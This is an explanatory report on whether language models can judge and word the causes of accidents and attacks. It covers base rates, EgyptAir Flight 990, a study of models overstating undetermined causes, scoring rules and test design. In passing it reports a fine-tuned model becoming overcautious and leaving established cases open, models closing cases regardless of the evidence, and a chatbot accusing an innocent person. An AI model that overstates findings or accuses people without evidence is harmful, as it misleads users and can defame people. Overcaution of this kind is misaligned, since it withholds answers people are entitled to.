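Oregon and Sverdlovsk are famous because the official accounts were wrong, so they are a selected sample, like Hargadon's list of official failures. The 13 outbreaks in Chen and colleagues' review are no better as a guide to frequencies, because researchers assembled them to test a scoring method. Eight of the 13 were unnatural, which doesn't mean that 62 percent of all outbreaks are.

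A better estimate would come from taking every incident of one kind over a fixed period and comparing the first official cause with the one investigators eventually established. If 2 percent of the incidents first blamed on a mundane cause turned out to be deliberate, then 2 percent would be a sensible starting estimate of the probability that an incident was deliberate after hearing such an account. This would remove the need to guess separately how often officials give such an account after attacks and after accidents, because the count already combines those figures with the base rate.

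The count would have to separate different kinds of reversal. If the official explanation changes from "tainted meat" to "a military accident", the change discredits the officials but doesn't reveal a hidden attack. Replacing one faulty component with another is an ordinary correction. Plane crashes would be a convenient place to start because investigators often publish both preliminary and final findings.

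Such a count would also need to be large. Even if none of 300 first accounts had later been replaced by a finding of a deliberate cause, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1 percent. The count would also miss any attack that nobody discovered, and the Oregon attack might have been one of these. Recent accounts have also had less time to be overturned. The Oregon account lasted about a year, and the Soviet government's account of Sverdlovsk lasted 13 years.

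## Do models know when the cause of an accident has not been established?

Investigators sometimes finish their work without establishing a cause. A chatbot asked to explain the accident then has to judge both which cause is most likely and whether the evidence establishes it. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that a failed relay caused a blackout, a 35 percent chance that a fallen line did and a 25 percent chance that a technician's mistake did. The relay is the most likely cause, but a chatbot that stated it as the cause would probably be wrong.

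Even when base rates make a cause highly probable, that may not be enough to establish it. If fallen lines cause 95 percent of outages during storms, the probability that a fallen line caused a particular storm outage is 95 percent before anyone has gone to look. A utility could sensibly send out a repair crew on that basis. An investigator would still wait until somebody had found the line before calling the cause established, because the 95 percent describes storm outages in general and establishing the cause of this one takes evidence from the outage itself.

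How much evidence is enough depends partly on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the probability that the suspected cause is right, A the cost of naming a wrong cause and B the cost of leaving the case open when the suspected cause was right. Naming the cause has the lower expected cost when

p > A / (A + B)

If naming a wrong cause is nine times as bad as failing to name the right one, naming a cause is justified only when it is more than 90 percent likely to be correct. An engineer deciding which part to replace first can act on a much lower probability.

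### What investigators mean by their terms

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, has to determine their "probable cause", but it doesn't attach a percentage to this finding. For example, the NTSB's *EgyptAir Flight 990* (2002) gives the probable cause as a pilot's control inputs, which took the plane out of normal flight and into the ocean. It then states that the "reason for the relief first officer's actions was not determined." The Egyptian Civil Aviation Authority's *Report of Investigation of Accident*, on the same crash, argues that nobody should state a probable cause without "sufficient conclusive evidence". "Probable cause" can therefore imply different standards of proof.

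A contributing factor makes an accident more likely or more severe but does not fully explain it. A missing guard on a fuel valve, for instance, makes it easier for a pilot to cut off the fuel by mistake.

"Undetermined" means that the evidence did not establish a cause in the detail investigators wanted. They may know that an engine lost power but not why. The word does not mean that all explanations are equally likely, and it would make sabotage more probable only if investigations of sabotage ended this way more often than investigations of accidents.

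### A test built from real investigations

Bi, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Not Until the Evidence Says So*, tested whether models can tell when to close a case. They assembled 731 cases:

| Source | Cases | Cause established | Cause left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three transport safety boards and one chemical safety board | 140 | 110 | 30 |
| NTSB aviation reports | 142 | 19 | 123 |
| US vehicle-defect investigations | 130 | 7 | 123 |
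| Server incidents at an internet company | 319 | 259 | 60 |

These shares depend on which reports the researchers collected and kept, so they do not show how often real investigations fail. The server incidents had no official reports, and the model GPT-6 Sol labelled which of them had an established cause. When it later investigated 39 of the incidents it had labelled as established, it closed only 5. The main results therefore leave out the server incidents and cover 64 test cases, 23 with an established cause and 41 without.

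The model being tested starts with a question, a short summary and, typically, four pieces of evidence. It also receives an index that lists every other item in the file under a neutral title. The median file has 115 items and the largest has 682. In each turn the model writes down its current hypotheses and can request up to 12 more items. Within 15 turns it has to close the case and state the cause, or leave the case open and say what is missing.

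In one case, a light aircraft twice failed to climb, then reached about 20 feet on its third take-off and hit trees. A test after the accident found low compression in one cylinder, but nobody had supervised the test and the maintenance records were unavailable. The official finding was a partial loss of engine power for undetermined reasons.

Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model with 9 billion parameters, stated that the cylinder showed a serious engine defect and closed the case. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash correctly identified the loss of power and wrote that nobody could determine the precise mechanical reason, but it also closed the case. A version of Qwen that the researchers had trained left the case open, citing the unsupervised test and the missing records. Gemini's mistake seems much milder than the untrained Qwen's, since anyone who read Gemini's whole answer would have learned that the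 reason was unknown.

To score the answers, a judge model compared each one with the official finding and the evidence it cited. An answer overstates if it presents as established something the evidence only suggests. Hedged statements don't count against it. The main judge was GPT-6 Sol, and Claude Sonnet 5 judged the same answers as a check. All figures are percentages:

| Model | Closed when the cause was established | Left open when it was not | Overstated (GPT-6 Sol) | Overstated (Sonnet 5) |
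|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 81 | 19 | 97 | 81 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100 | 59 | 91 | 55 |
| Qwen after fine-tuning | 45 | 94 | 35 | 11 |
| Qwen after reinforcement learning as well | 81 | 85 | 38 | 20 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 78 | 85 | – | 5 |

Gemini identified the right cause in 84 percent of cases, but it also treated the cause as settled in 17 of the 41 cases that investigators had left undetermined. Investigators had established a cause in only 23 of the 40 cases it treated as settled.

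The 91 percent figure for overstatement depends heavily on the judge. In a sample of 50 answers from other models, GPT-6 Sol flagged overstatement in 70 percent, Grok 4.7 in 72 percent and Sonnet 5 in 28 percent. GPT-6 Sol and Sonnet 5 agreed on only half of the answers. All three flagged much less overstatement in the trained models, so the improvement is better established than any single percentage.

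Bi and colleagues conclude that knowing when to close a case "does not come with capability", but their results for GPT-6 Sol suggest otherwise. Without special training, it left most undetermined cases open, and the judge, Sonnet 5, found overstatement in only 5 percent of its answers. The comparison somewhat favours GPT-6 Sol, because one of the judge's reference answers was written earlier by GPT-6 Sol itself. Still, the safer conclusion is that capable models differ a lot in this respect.

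### Does the decision depend on the evidence?

A model could name a cause out of habit and still be right in many cases. To check for this, the researchers removed the evidence supporting a conclusion from one copy of the case file. For comparison, they removed the same number of other items from another copy.

In one vehicle case, investigators had found that faulty connectors could disable side air bags. The file contained 5,235 warranty claims, a record of a repair campaign for the connectors, and crash tests with the air bags disabled. The fine-tuned model closed the case when the researchers removed two unrelated items, but left it open when they removed the repair record and the crash tests, because the warranty claims did not show why the parts had failed. The untrained model closed the case on the warranty claims alone.

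Across 23 such cases, Gemini closed 100 percent of them when unrelated evidence was removed and 93 percent when the key evidence was removed. It was only 1.08 times as likely to close when the file contained the key evidence, so its decision to close is almost useless as a sign that the evidence was there. The ratio was 2.0 for the fine-tuned model and 2.4 for GPT-6 Sol, although the evidence treated as key was what GPT-6 Sol itself had cited. Some files may also have held enough other evidence to justify closing, and 23 cases is a small sample.

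### Teaching a model to leave cases open

The researchers first trained Qwen on worked examples. They gave GPT-6 Sol each file with the official analysis and outcome, and it wrote a step-by-step investigation leading to that outcome. The examples included a ledger that marked each hypothesis as open, favoured or weakened. After automatic checks and an audit by GPT-6 Sol, the researchers had 545 examples, which they fine-tuned Qwen to imitate.

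Fine-tuning made Qwen more careful but barely better at identifying the right cause. The share of its causal claims backed by evidence it had read rose from 26 to 78 percent, while the share of answers with the right cause rose only from 54 to 56 percent. The share of answers that were both right and free of overstatement rose from 3 to 43 percent, compared with 9 percent for Gemini.

The examples of undetermined cases mattered most. When the researchers left them out, the fine-tuned model never left a case open and overstated in 84 percent of its answers. Without fine-tuning, the model still overstated in 95 percent of its answers when asked to keep a ledger.

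But the fine-tuned model was now too cautious, and closed fewer than half of the cases with an established cause. In one of these cases, a pilot lost engine power after switching fuel tanks. Tests showed that an unguarded valve, left on, had cut off the fuel. Gemini correctly closed the case, but the fine-tuned model misread the results and left the case open. The fine-tuned model also named specific missing evidence in only 32 percent of the cases it left open, while Gemini did so in every case it left open.

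A second stage used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens those that earn a higher reward. The reward was

r = D + s

where D is +1 if the decision to close or leave open matched the official outcome and −1 if it did not, and s is a penalty for faults such as citing evidence the model had never read. The model now closed 81 percent of the established cases and left 85 percent of the others open. When the researchers also rewarded every answer for how highly a judge rated it, the model closed only 17 percent of the established cases.

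Some of the improvement may come from recognising a case's source. A rule that used only each source's base rate, closing every safety-board case and leaving every NTSB and vehicle case open, would score 83.0 percent, averaged over the two kinds of case. The model scored 83.3 percent. Within a single source, the rule can score only 50 percent, while the model averaged 74, compared with 60 before this stage and 77 for Gemini. The model had therefore learned more than the rule, but removing the key evidence now lowered its closure rate by 16 points instead of 26. It also discussed the main alternative explanation in only 17 percent of answers, down from 38.

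The researchers chose this final version partly by its results on 22 of the 64 test cases, so its scores may be slightly too high. They also tested the models on unfamiliar material, including medical cases and pipeline accidents. No model was clearly better than chance within any one field, so it is uncertain whether this training would help with a blackout. The study did not compare deliberate causes with mundane ones.

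### EgyptAir Flight 990

On 31 October 1999, EgyptAir Flight 990, a Boeing 767 flying from New York to Cairo, crashed into the Atlantic and killed all 217 people on board. In the first hours, anyone estimating whether someone had crashed it on purpose could rely only on data about crashes in general. Pasha and Stokes (2018), in *Reflecting on the Germanwings Disaster*, report 24 pilot suicides in 7,244 fatal American aircraft accidents from 1993 to 2012, or 0.33 percent. *Copycats in Pilot Aircraft-Assisted Suicides after the Germanwings Incident* reports 9 in 1,746, or 0.5 percent, for a later seven-year period. Only one passenger died in those nine crashes, so they provide little evidence about airliners.

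According to figures compiled by Bloomberg (Insurance Journal, 2022), three airliner crashes counted as murder-suicides by pilots killed 422 people between 2012 and 2021, while other causes killed 1,745 people on Western-built jets. Deliberate acts account for 19 percent of these deaths, but probably a much smaller share of crashes, because a deliberate crash usually kills everyone on board. The 422 include the 239 people on Malaysia Airlines Flight 370, which disappeared in 2014. Investigators thought someone had probably diverted it on purpose, but did not establish who or why. Counting those 239 deaths under other causes would reduce the deliberate share to 8 percent.

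Other statistics don't help with this question. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) excludes sabotage, terrorism and suicide by definition, so a chatbot that took its base rate from there would put the rate of deliberate crashes at zero. Even the total number of crashes varies by source. For 2025, FlightGlobal counts 11 fatal airline accidents, while the airline association IATA counts eight, according to AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025*.

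Suppose that 20 in every 1,000 fatal airliner crashes are deliberate acts by a pilot. This table shows how the reference class could narrow as facts arrive. All the counts are invented:

| Crashes in the class | Deliberate | Other | Share deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fatal airliner crashes | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| Those with a steep dive from cruising height and no distress call | 16 | 48 | 25% |
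| Those in which a pilot, alone, also switched off the autopilot, cut the power and pushed the nose down | 12 | 2 | 86% |

Deliberate acts make up a small share of the first class and a large share of the third, even though the third contains fewer of them. As with the wartime outage, the facts used to narrow the class can't also count as further evidence.

It is hard to decide whether Flight 990 belongs in the third row. According to the NTSB, the captain left the cockpit at 1:48 a.m., leaving the relief first officer alone. About 90 seconds later the autopilot disconnected with no warning tone, a sign that someone had switched it off by hand. The throttles then moved to idle and the nose dropped. The captain came back, asked what was happening, and repeatedly told the first officer to "pull with me". By then the two halves of the elevator, the tail surface that raises and lowers the nose,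 were pointing in opposite directions, and someone had shut off the engines. The NTSB examined four possible failures in depth. None matched the recorded movements, and test pilots consistently recovered from the failures in a simulator.

The Egyptian Civil Aviation Authority objected that the recorder had logged the position of the elevators but not the force on the controls. Its investigators questioned whether the first officer had been alone. They found sheared rivets and a sheared pin in the controls of the right elevator, and argued that the impact with the water could not have caused all of this damage. They also thought the first officer might have been avoiding another object, and complained that the United States had withheld radar data. They concluded that the evidence was "not sufficient" to identify one cause, but that a mechanical defect was "plausible and likely".

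That is consistent, since a cause can be likely without being established. Their claim that there was no evidence at all for a deliberate act is harder to defend. The first officer showed no audible surprise when the plane dived and did not call for help, which is evidence, though not conclusive.

His words attracted more attention. He said "I rely on God" eleven times, and an early translation, "I place my fate in the hands of God", sounded like a farewell. Egyptian officials explained that people often use the phrase when starting an everyday task. If pilots say it as often on ordinary flights as before a suicide, the words themselves have a likelihood ratio of 1. The NTSB's better argument is that he kept repeating them calmly during the dive.

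Learmount, in *The Egyptians and the Americans will never agree on EgyptAir 990*, writes that the two sides' interpretations converge only on the flight path. They were slightly closer than that, because the Egyptians accepted that someone had probably switched off the autopilot by hand. Their main disagreement, over what caused the damage to the elevator controls, can be expressed as a likelihood ratio. If that damage is three times as likely after a mechanical failure as after a deliberate dive, the odds of a deliberate dive in the table's last row fall from 12:2 to 12:6, and its probability falls from 86 to 67 percent. If the impact would have caused the same damage in either case, the probability stays at 86 percent. Both sides had interests at stake, since Boeing is an American company and the Egyptian state owns EgyptAir, so the data they published deserve more weight than their verdicts.

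Neither figure is an estimate for Flight 990. Few crashes resemble it, and the causes of some of those are also disputed. One example is the 1997 crash of SilkAir Flight 185, which Pasha and Stokes list only as a possible murder-suicide.

The American finding does not establish intent. Insurance Journal nevertheless states that the crash "was found to be an intentional act", which is the kind of overstatement that Bi and colleagues measured in models. The case cannot be classified simply as open or closed, because the NTSB determined who moved the controls but not why.

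### Wording an uncertain cause

American intelligence agencies use a standard scale to keep words and probabilities in line:

| Term | Probability (%) |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5 |
| Very unlikely | 5–20 |
| Unlikely | 20–45 |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55 |
| Likely | 55–80 |
| Very likely | 80–95 |
| Almost certain | 95–99 |

On this scale, the three stages of the invented example would be "almost no chance", "unlikely" and "very likely". "Almost no chance" poorly describes something that happens in one crash in 50, and the scale has no terms for probabilities below 1 percent. For rare causes, a chatbot should also give the number, such as "about 2 percent".

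The scale also has no term for whether anyone has established the cause, so a chatbot has to say that separately. In the first hours, it should say that nobody knows the cause and give rough base rates. Once radar data show a steep dive, it can say that a deliberate act is unlikely but much more probable than in most crashes. If the recorders then show the inputs in the last row, "very likely" is reasonable, but "the pilot crashed the plane" is not, because that sentence presents an inference as a finding. The chatbot should also avoid naming a suspect before investigators do, because it may accuse an innocent person, as Grok did with the banker.

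Once the final reports are published, a chatbot's wording should match what each investigation found. For Flight 990, it could say that American investigators attributed the crash to the relief first officer's control inputs without determining why he made them, and that Egyptian investigators disagreed and considered a mechanical defect likely.

For an unexplained crash at the second stage, using the invented figures, a good answer might read:

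> Nobody has established why the plane crashed. Radar shows that it dived steeply from cruising height, and there was no distress call. A technical failure, a mistake by the crew or bad weather is still more likely than a deliberate act, which has a probability of very roughly 25 percent. That figure is uncertain because few crashes look like this one. The airline says the plane had no known faults, but it has not yet examined the wreckage. The flight recorders matter most now. A deliberate act becomes much less likely if they show the crew struggling to pull the nose up, and much more likely if they show someone switching off the autopilot and holding the nose down.

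## How can calibration on causes be measured?

To check whether estimates like that 25 percent are well calibrated, researchers need many incidents whose causes investigators later established, and the chatbot must answer using only the evidence people had early on. No published test seems to do all of this for incidents, but most of the methods it would need exist, mainly in forecasting tests.

### Choosing incidents and freezing the evidence

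Researchers should begin with a rule that selects incidents before anyone looks at their causes, such as every outage in one country that cut off more than 50,000 customers in a given year. Picking cases from the news would be easier, but the sample would contain too many attacks. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem with forecasting questions written from news reports, since newspapers rarely report that something unsurprising failed to happen.

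The incidents should also have happened after the model's training data ends. The model's release date is a safer limit than the cut-off date its developer publishes, which is only a rough guide. GPT-4o gave its cut-off as October 2023, but when Paleka and colleagues told it the date was November 2023, it described a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November. This may have been a guess, because the press had already discussed the visit in October.

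Waiting for official reports makes the test slow. The NTSB published its report on EgyptAir Flight 990 more than two years after the crash, and after a delay that long, few people still use the chatbot that was tested. Researchers can at least question each new model on the day of an incident, store its answers and score them when the report comes out.

Researchers should also save the news reports, data and official statements available, say, an hour, a day and a week after an incident. Later models can then answer from the same files, and researchers can check whether new evidence improves the estimates. New evidence doesn't always help. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) gave seven models part of a person's health profile, asked whether the person had diabetes, and then revealed the rest. For every model except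 GPT-4o, the second estimate was less accurate than the first.

For each incident, the model divides 100 percent among the same list of causes: equipment fault, human error, weather or another natural cause, deliberate act, and "other". The list stays the same because including "deliberate act" only when somebody suspected one would give the model a clue. *WorldReasoner* (2026) asks only for the chosen answer and a confidence. This is simpler, but an answer of "equipment fault, 55 percent" doesn't show whether the model gave a deliberate act 2 percent or 40 percent.

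When the final reports appear, two people who haven't seen the model's answers sort each finding into one of the five categories. Researchers can't score the probabilities for incidents with no established cause, but they can still check whether the model overstates how much is known, as Bi and colleagues did.

### Scoring the probabilities

The Brier score for one incident is

(p − y)²

where p is the probability the model gave to a deliberate cause, and y is 1 if the cause was deliberate and 0 if it was not. Suppose the model believes the probability is q but reports p. The score it should expect is

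q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Only (p − q)² depends on the report, and it is smallest when p equals q. The model therefore does best, on average, by reporting what it believes, which makes the rule proper.

The logarithmic score is also proper. It is

y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)

and higher is better, with 0 the maximum. It is much more sensitive to small probabilities. If an attack did happen, a model that had given it 1 percent gets a Brier score of 0.98, and one that had given it 0.1 percent gets 0.998, which is hardly different. Their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −6.9.

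An answer of 0 percent would score minus infinity, so researchers usually set a floor. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) and *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) both use 0.001. With that floor, one in a thousand and one in a million get the same score, so a test of very rare causes would need a lower one.

Suppose now that a test has 100 incidents, five of them deliberate. The table compares three ways of answering, with scores averaged over the incidents and the same floor:

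| Probability given to a deliberate cause | Accuracy (%) | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 percent | 95 | 0.05 | −0.35 |
| Always 5 percent | 95 | 0.0475 | −0.20 |
| 50 percent for ten suspicious incidents, including all five deliberate ones, and 1 percent for the rest | 95 | 0.025 | −0.08 |

For the last row, each of the ten suspicious incidents contributes 0.25 to the Brier score and each of the other 90 contributes 0.0001. The total is 2.509, or about 0.025 per incident.

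Accuracy doesn't show the difference because it depends only on which side of 50 percent an answer falls. Always answering 0 percent and always answering 5 percent both count as "not deliberate" every time. The ten answers of 50 percent fall exactly on the line, but five are wrong whether we count them all as "deliberate" or all as "not deliberate".

Accuracy on one kind of incident can be even more misleading. In *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language* (2026), a small Llama model appeared to recognise 98 to 99 percent of instrument faults because it answered "instrument" for 258 of the 260 incidents.

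Always answering 5 percent is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help an investigator decide where to look. The answers in the last row narrow the search to ten incidents, but they are slightly less well calibrated because none of the 90 incidents given 1 percent was deliberate. A test that measured only calibration would therefore give a better score to always answering 5 percent.

The Brier score can be split into parts that show this:

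Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Resolution measures how much the frequency of deliberate causes differs between groups of incidents given different probabilities. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate, so it is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 in all three rows. Always answering 5 percent has no calibration error and no resolution, so it scores 0.0475. In the last row, the calibration error is about 0.0001 and the resolution is 0.0225.

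With more than two causes, the Brier score adds up the squared errors for all of them. Suppose a model gives 55 percent to an equipment fault, 20 to human error, 15 to a natural cause, 5 to a deliberate act and 5 to "other". If the cause was an equipment fault, the score is

0.45² + 0.20² + 0.15² + 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.27

Giving each of the five causes 20 percent would score 0.8. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) divides the sum by the number of outcomes, which would turn a score of 0.27 into 0.054, so scores from different papers may not be comparable.

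An average over different kinds of incident can also hide how well a model handles the rare ones. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions about events with a 5 percent base rate and 50 about events with even odds. A forecaster who is perfect on the rare events but knows nothing about the others scores about 0.125, where lower is better. One who knows only the base rate of the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the others scores about 0.1. A test of incident explanation should therefore report results for ordinary outages separately from disputed ones.

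### Changing one thing at a time

Real incidents show whether a model's probabilities are right but not why they go wrong. For that, researchers can write pairs of descriptions that differ in one respect and check whether the estimate changes as it should:

| What changes | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Salient cue | Add a flash that failing and sabotaged equipment produce equally often | No change |
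| Stated base rate | One outage in five is sabotage, instead of one in 100 | The odds of sabotage become about 25 times as high |
| Source's record | The source denying sabotage is right 90 percent of the time, instead of 50 | The denial lowers a 10 percent estimate to 1.2 percent, instead of leaving it at 10 |
| Source's title | A ministry, instead of a local engineer with the same record and the same access | No change |
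| Strength of evidence | Two cables cut miles apart, instead of one | The probability of sabotage rises |

Odds are a better measure of the changes than percentage points. Raising the base rate from one in 100 to one in five raises the probability of sabotage by 19 points if there is no other evidence, and by 51 points if a resident has reported the van, but the odds rise by the same factor in both cases. Researchers can also vary how precisely they state the rate, as Cho and Koshiyama did by giving no rate, a hint such as "most applicants are rejected", or an exact figure.

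Each pair needs a control, because any added sentence may change the answer. A sentence about an armchair changed how often Gemma mentioned duty. If a model's estimate moves as much for an armchair as for a flash, the flash did not cause the change. Evidence is harder to remove completely than to add, because another document may repeat the same fact. After Bi and colleagues removed the key evidence from 62 case files, only 20 showed no possible repetition of it in their check.

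Another kind of pair keeps the evidence the same and changes the question. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) uses such pairs with diagnostic evidence and gives credit only if a model answers both versions correctly. For instance, tool marks on a cable are good evidence that somebody cut it but weak evidence about whether a foreign government ordered the attack, so a model that treated the marks as proof of both would get no credit.

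Researchers can write as many pairs as they like because they don't need to know the true cause of any incident. But the correct response is clear only if the description supplies the relevant frequencies. If it omits how often failing transformers flash, a model that raises its estimate may have updated correctly from a mistaken belief about that frequency. Researchers would be able to tell a wrong belief from wrong arithmetic by asking the model for those frequencies separately.

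### Test sets that don't resemble the world

Paired questions can also reveal a habit of answering yes or no. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, turned published discoveries into questions about whether researchers would achieve a particular result by a particular month. The correct answer was always yes. They then altered details to produce questions with the answer no, and calculated

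bias index = accuracy on original questions − accuracy on altered questions

A model that always says yes scores +1, and one that always says no scores −1. The last column is the average of the first two:

| Model | Original right (%) | Altered right (%) | Bias index | All questions right (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 17.6 | 77.6 | −0.6 | 51.8 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4o | 19.0 | 76.6 | −0.6 | 51.9 | 47.8 |
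| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.6 | 70.0 | −0.4 | 51.3 | 48.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46.7 | 49.2 | 0.0 | 48.1 | 48.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.5 | 39.7 | +0.2 | 49.9 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3.3 | 93.2 | 9.2 | +0.8 | 45.3 | 51.2 |

Altered questions made up 57 percent of the total, so always answering no would have been right more often than any of the models. Llama 3.3, which answered yes to nearly everything, ranks last by the share of all questions right and second by the average, but neither ranking is much evidence of its ability to forecast.

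For incidents, the index would be accuracy on deliberate cases minus accuracy on mundane ones. A strongly negative value could come from a bias against suspecting intent or from good judgement. If 5 percent of incidents are deliberate and the early evidence is weak, a well-calibrated model that has to label each incident deliberate or mundane will nearly always choose mundane.

The scientific questions have the same problem. GPT-5.4 answered "no" to a question about opioids partly because the base rate for such a specific result was low. That is sensible reasoning about the world, but 43 percent of the questions described results that scientists had published. Some of the "no" answers in the answer key are also doubtful, because they mean only that the original paper did not support the altered claim, and another paper might have supported it.

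A test with 50 deliberate and 50 mundane incidents would mislead in a similar way. In the earlier example, the model gave 50 percent to ten suspicious incidents. If it answered the same way on this test, it would give 50 percent to all 50 deliberate incidents and to about one in 19 of the mundane ones, or two or three. About 95 percent of the incidents at 50 percent would then be deliberate, so a well-calibrated model would seem far too cautious. Researchers can correct for this by counting each mundane incident 19 times, which restores the 5 percent base rate.

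There is good reason to include extra deliberate cases in a test set, because five are too few to learn much from. The test of Grunow and Finke's method had the same problem with its five natural outbreaks. If 5 percent of incidents are deliberate, it would take about 2,000 incidents to get 100 deliberate ones without extra sampling.

### Leaked answers

Researchers who didn't save the evidence at the time may try to recover it with a search engine's date filter. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this on about 390 forecasting questions in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. For 71 percent of the questions, Google's filter returned at least one page with major information from after the chosen date, and for 41 percent, at least one page revealed the answer. The figures for DuckDuckGo were 81 and 55 percent. Some sites had updated old pages, displayed recent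 headlines beside old articles or given the wrong date. One timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, so it revealed the answer to a question about whether there would be one by 2024.

These leaks can make a poor forecaster look skilled. On 93 questions for which Google had returned the answer, GPT-OSS-120B had a Brier score of 0.24 with clean pages and 0.11 with pages that leaked it. Always answering 50 percent would score 0.25.

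Search rankings can leak later information even when the pages themselves are old. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, and the Wuhan Institute of Virology featured prominently, though it became famous only during the pandemic. A model that used such results to judge the origin of COVID-19 as of January 2020 would be relying on a selection of pages shaped by the later debate.

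Researchers can also recover the early evidence from official reports, if they can separate the facts from the conclusions. *Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) did this for 988 cases, including 103 from accident reports that the NTSB and the US Chemical Safety Board released in 2025 or later. GPT-5.4 rewrote each accident report, keeping details such as times and measurements but removing the experts' verdicts and statements about causes. A second AI agent checked whether the new text still revealed the answer, and if it did, GPT-5.4 rewrote it again.

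Fifteen models then proposed explanations worth investigating, and another model compared these proposals in pairs. In the accident cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked first with a rating of 1,722, ahead of the explanations drawn from the official reports, which were rated 1,674. The judging criteria were support, variety and usefulness, and did not include probability. A model could therefore gain credit for listing sabotage as a possibility, whether its estimate of the probability was 1 percent or 40 percent. The same texts could be used to test calibration if researchers asked for probabilities and compared them with the findings.

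Researchers would first have to check the texts more thoroughly. Experts approved 92 percent of a sample of 60 cases, but the sample included no accidents. Zhong and colleagues also set no date limit for their 146 cases about computer failures, so the models' training data may include accounts of those failures. Some of the accident reports could also be in the training data, since GPT-5.4's runs to August 2025, according to Wu and colleagues.

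Removing a report's conclusions also doesn't undo the investigators' choice of facts. A final report on the November ground stop would describe the router in El Dorado at length because investigators know it mattered. On the day of the stop, that router was one of a great many devices that could have failed.

### When the answer key is an official finding

Official findings are especially problematic as the answer key for a test of deference to officials. If a utility blames a fault on the first day and repeats that explanation in its own report, a model that repeats whatever the utility says gets full marks. A test scored in 1985 would have accepted the Soviet government's false explanation, tainted meat, as the right answer for the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak.

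The finding should therefore come from a different body than the early account, and preferably rest on evidence that outsiders can check, such as logs or a trial. Researchers should report separate scores for cases where the finding confirmed the early account and cases where it didn't. Running each case with and without the official statement would show how much the statement changed the model's answer.

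Even independent investigators can miss deliberate acts. Suppose they recognise four in five and never mistake an accident for a deliberate act. When the true probability of a deliberate act is 50 percent, they will report one 40 percent of the time, so a model scored against their findings gets the best expected score by answering 40 percent rather than 50.

Errors in the other direction matter more when attacks are rare. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1 to 5 percent when an AI search system decides how forecasting questions turned out. If 2 percent of the 95 mundane incidents in the earlier example were wrongly labelled deliberate, there would be about two mislabelled incidents alongside the five real attacks.

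### Whether the words match the number

A model's stated probability may not match its other behavior. Pal and colleagues asked models for the probability of future events and then had them bet on the same events at a prediction market's odds. Even the most consistent model bet in the direction implied by its own probability no more than 79 percent of the time, and the GPT models often did so less than half the time. These were older models, and most people don't ask a chatbot to bet, but the result is a reason not to judge an answer by its stated probability alone.

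A chatbot could write three vivid paragraphs about sabotage but assign it a probability of only 10 percent. To measure what the text conveys without the number, researchers can remove the number, ask readers how likely they think sabotage is after reading the text, and score their estimates in the same way as the model's. If the readers' average estimate is 40 percent and the cause turns out to be a faulty relay, that average has a Brier score of 0.16, compared with 0.01 for the model's estimate.

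An AI judge could read the answers more cheaply. But AI judges can disagree, as they did about overstatement in Bi and colleagues' study, so people should read at least a sample.

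## How can models be trained to weigh causes better?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published documents describing how they want their models to behave. In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated in its confidence and says that seeking the truth can mean disagreeing with experts. It wants Claude to give balanced information on contested questions, but to answer plainly where the evidence is clear.

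OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls its formal framework for model behavior. An early 2025 version included the rules "Assume an objective point of view" and "Express uncertainty", according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* by the blogger thezvi. An update on 18 August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. The question "Which group sabotaged the grid?" contains such a premise if there is no evidence of sabotage.

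The companies seem to differ in how strictly they require a model to be calibrated. Anthropic treats calibration as part of honesty, and it wants Claude to be honest almost without exception. In the early 2025 Spec, "Express uncertainty" was a guideline, the lowest level of authority, while the rule against lying was one level higher.

Both documents are targets for training, but a model couldn't use either to work out whether the chance of sabotage is 5 percent or 40 percent. It needs good estimates to imitate, or a reward for making them, to learn this.

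### Imitating an ideal reasoner

Google Research tried imitation on a task where the ideal estimates are known. In each of five rounds, a simulated traveller chose among three flights and a model had to predict the choice. The flights differed in departure time, duration, number of stops and cost, and each traveller had fixed preferences that the model could learn only from earlier choices. A program that applied Bayes' rule to those choices was right 81 percent of the time by the last round. The language models did much worse, and many stopped improving after the first round.

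The researchers then fine-tuned models on two kinds of example. In one, an "oracle" with access to the traveller's preferences always picked the right flight. In the other, the Bayesian program made its best guess, which was often wrong in the early rounds. Models trained to imitate the Bayesian program consistently did better, even though its examples contained more wrong answers.

The likely reason is that the oracle used information the model didn't have. Suppose the early evidence supports a 5 percent chance of sabotage in each of 20 training cases. A Bayesian teacher would answer "5 percent" in all 20, while an oracle would label each case with its true cause. About 36 percent of the time, none of the 20 would be sabotage, and a model trained on the oracle's labels could learn that such evidence never means sabotage. If one or two cases were sabotage, the model might pick up on an irrelevant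 detail of those cases.

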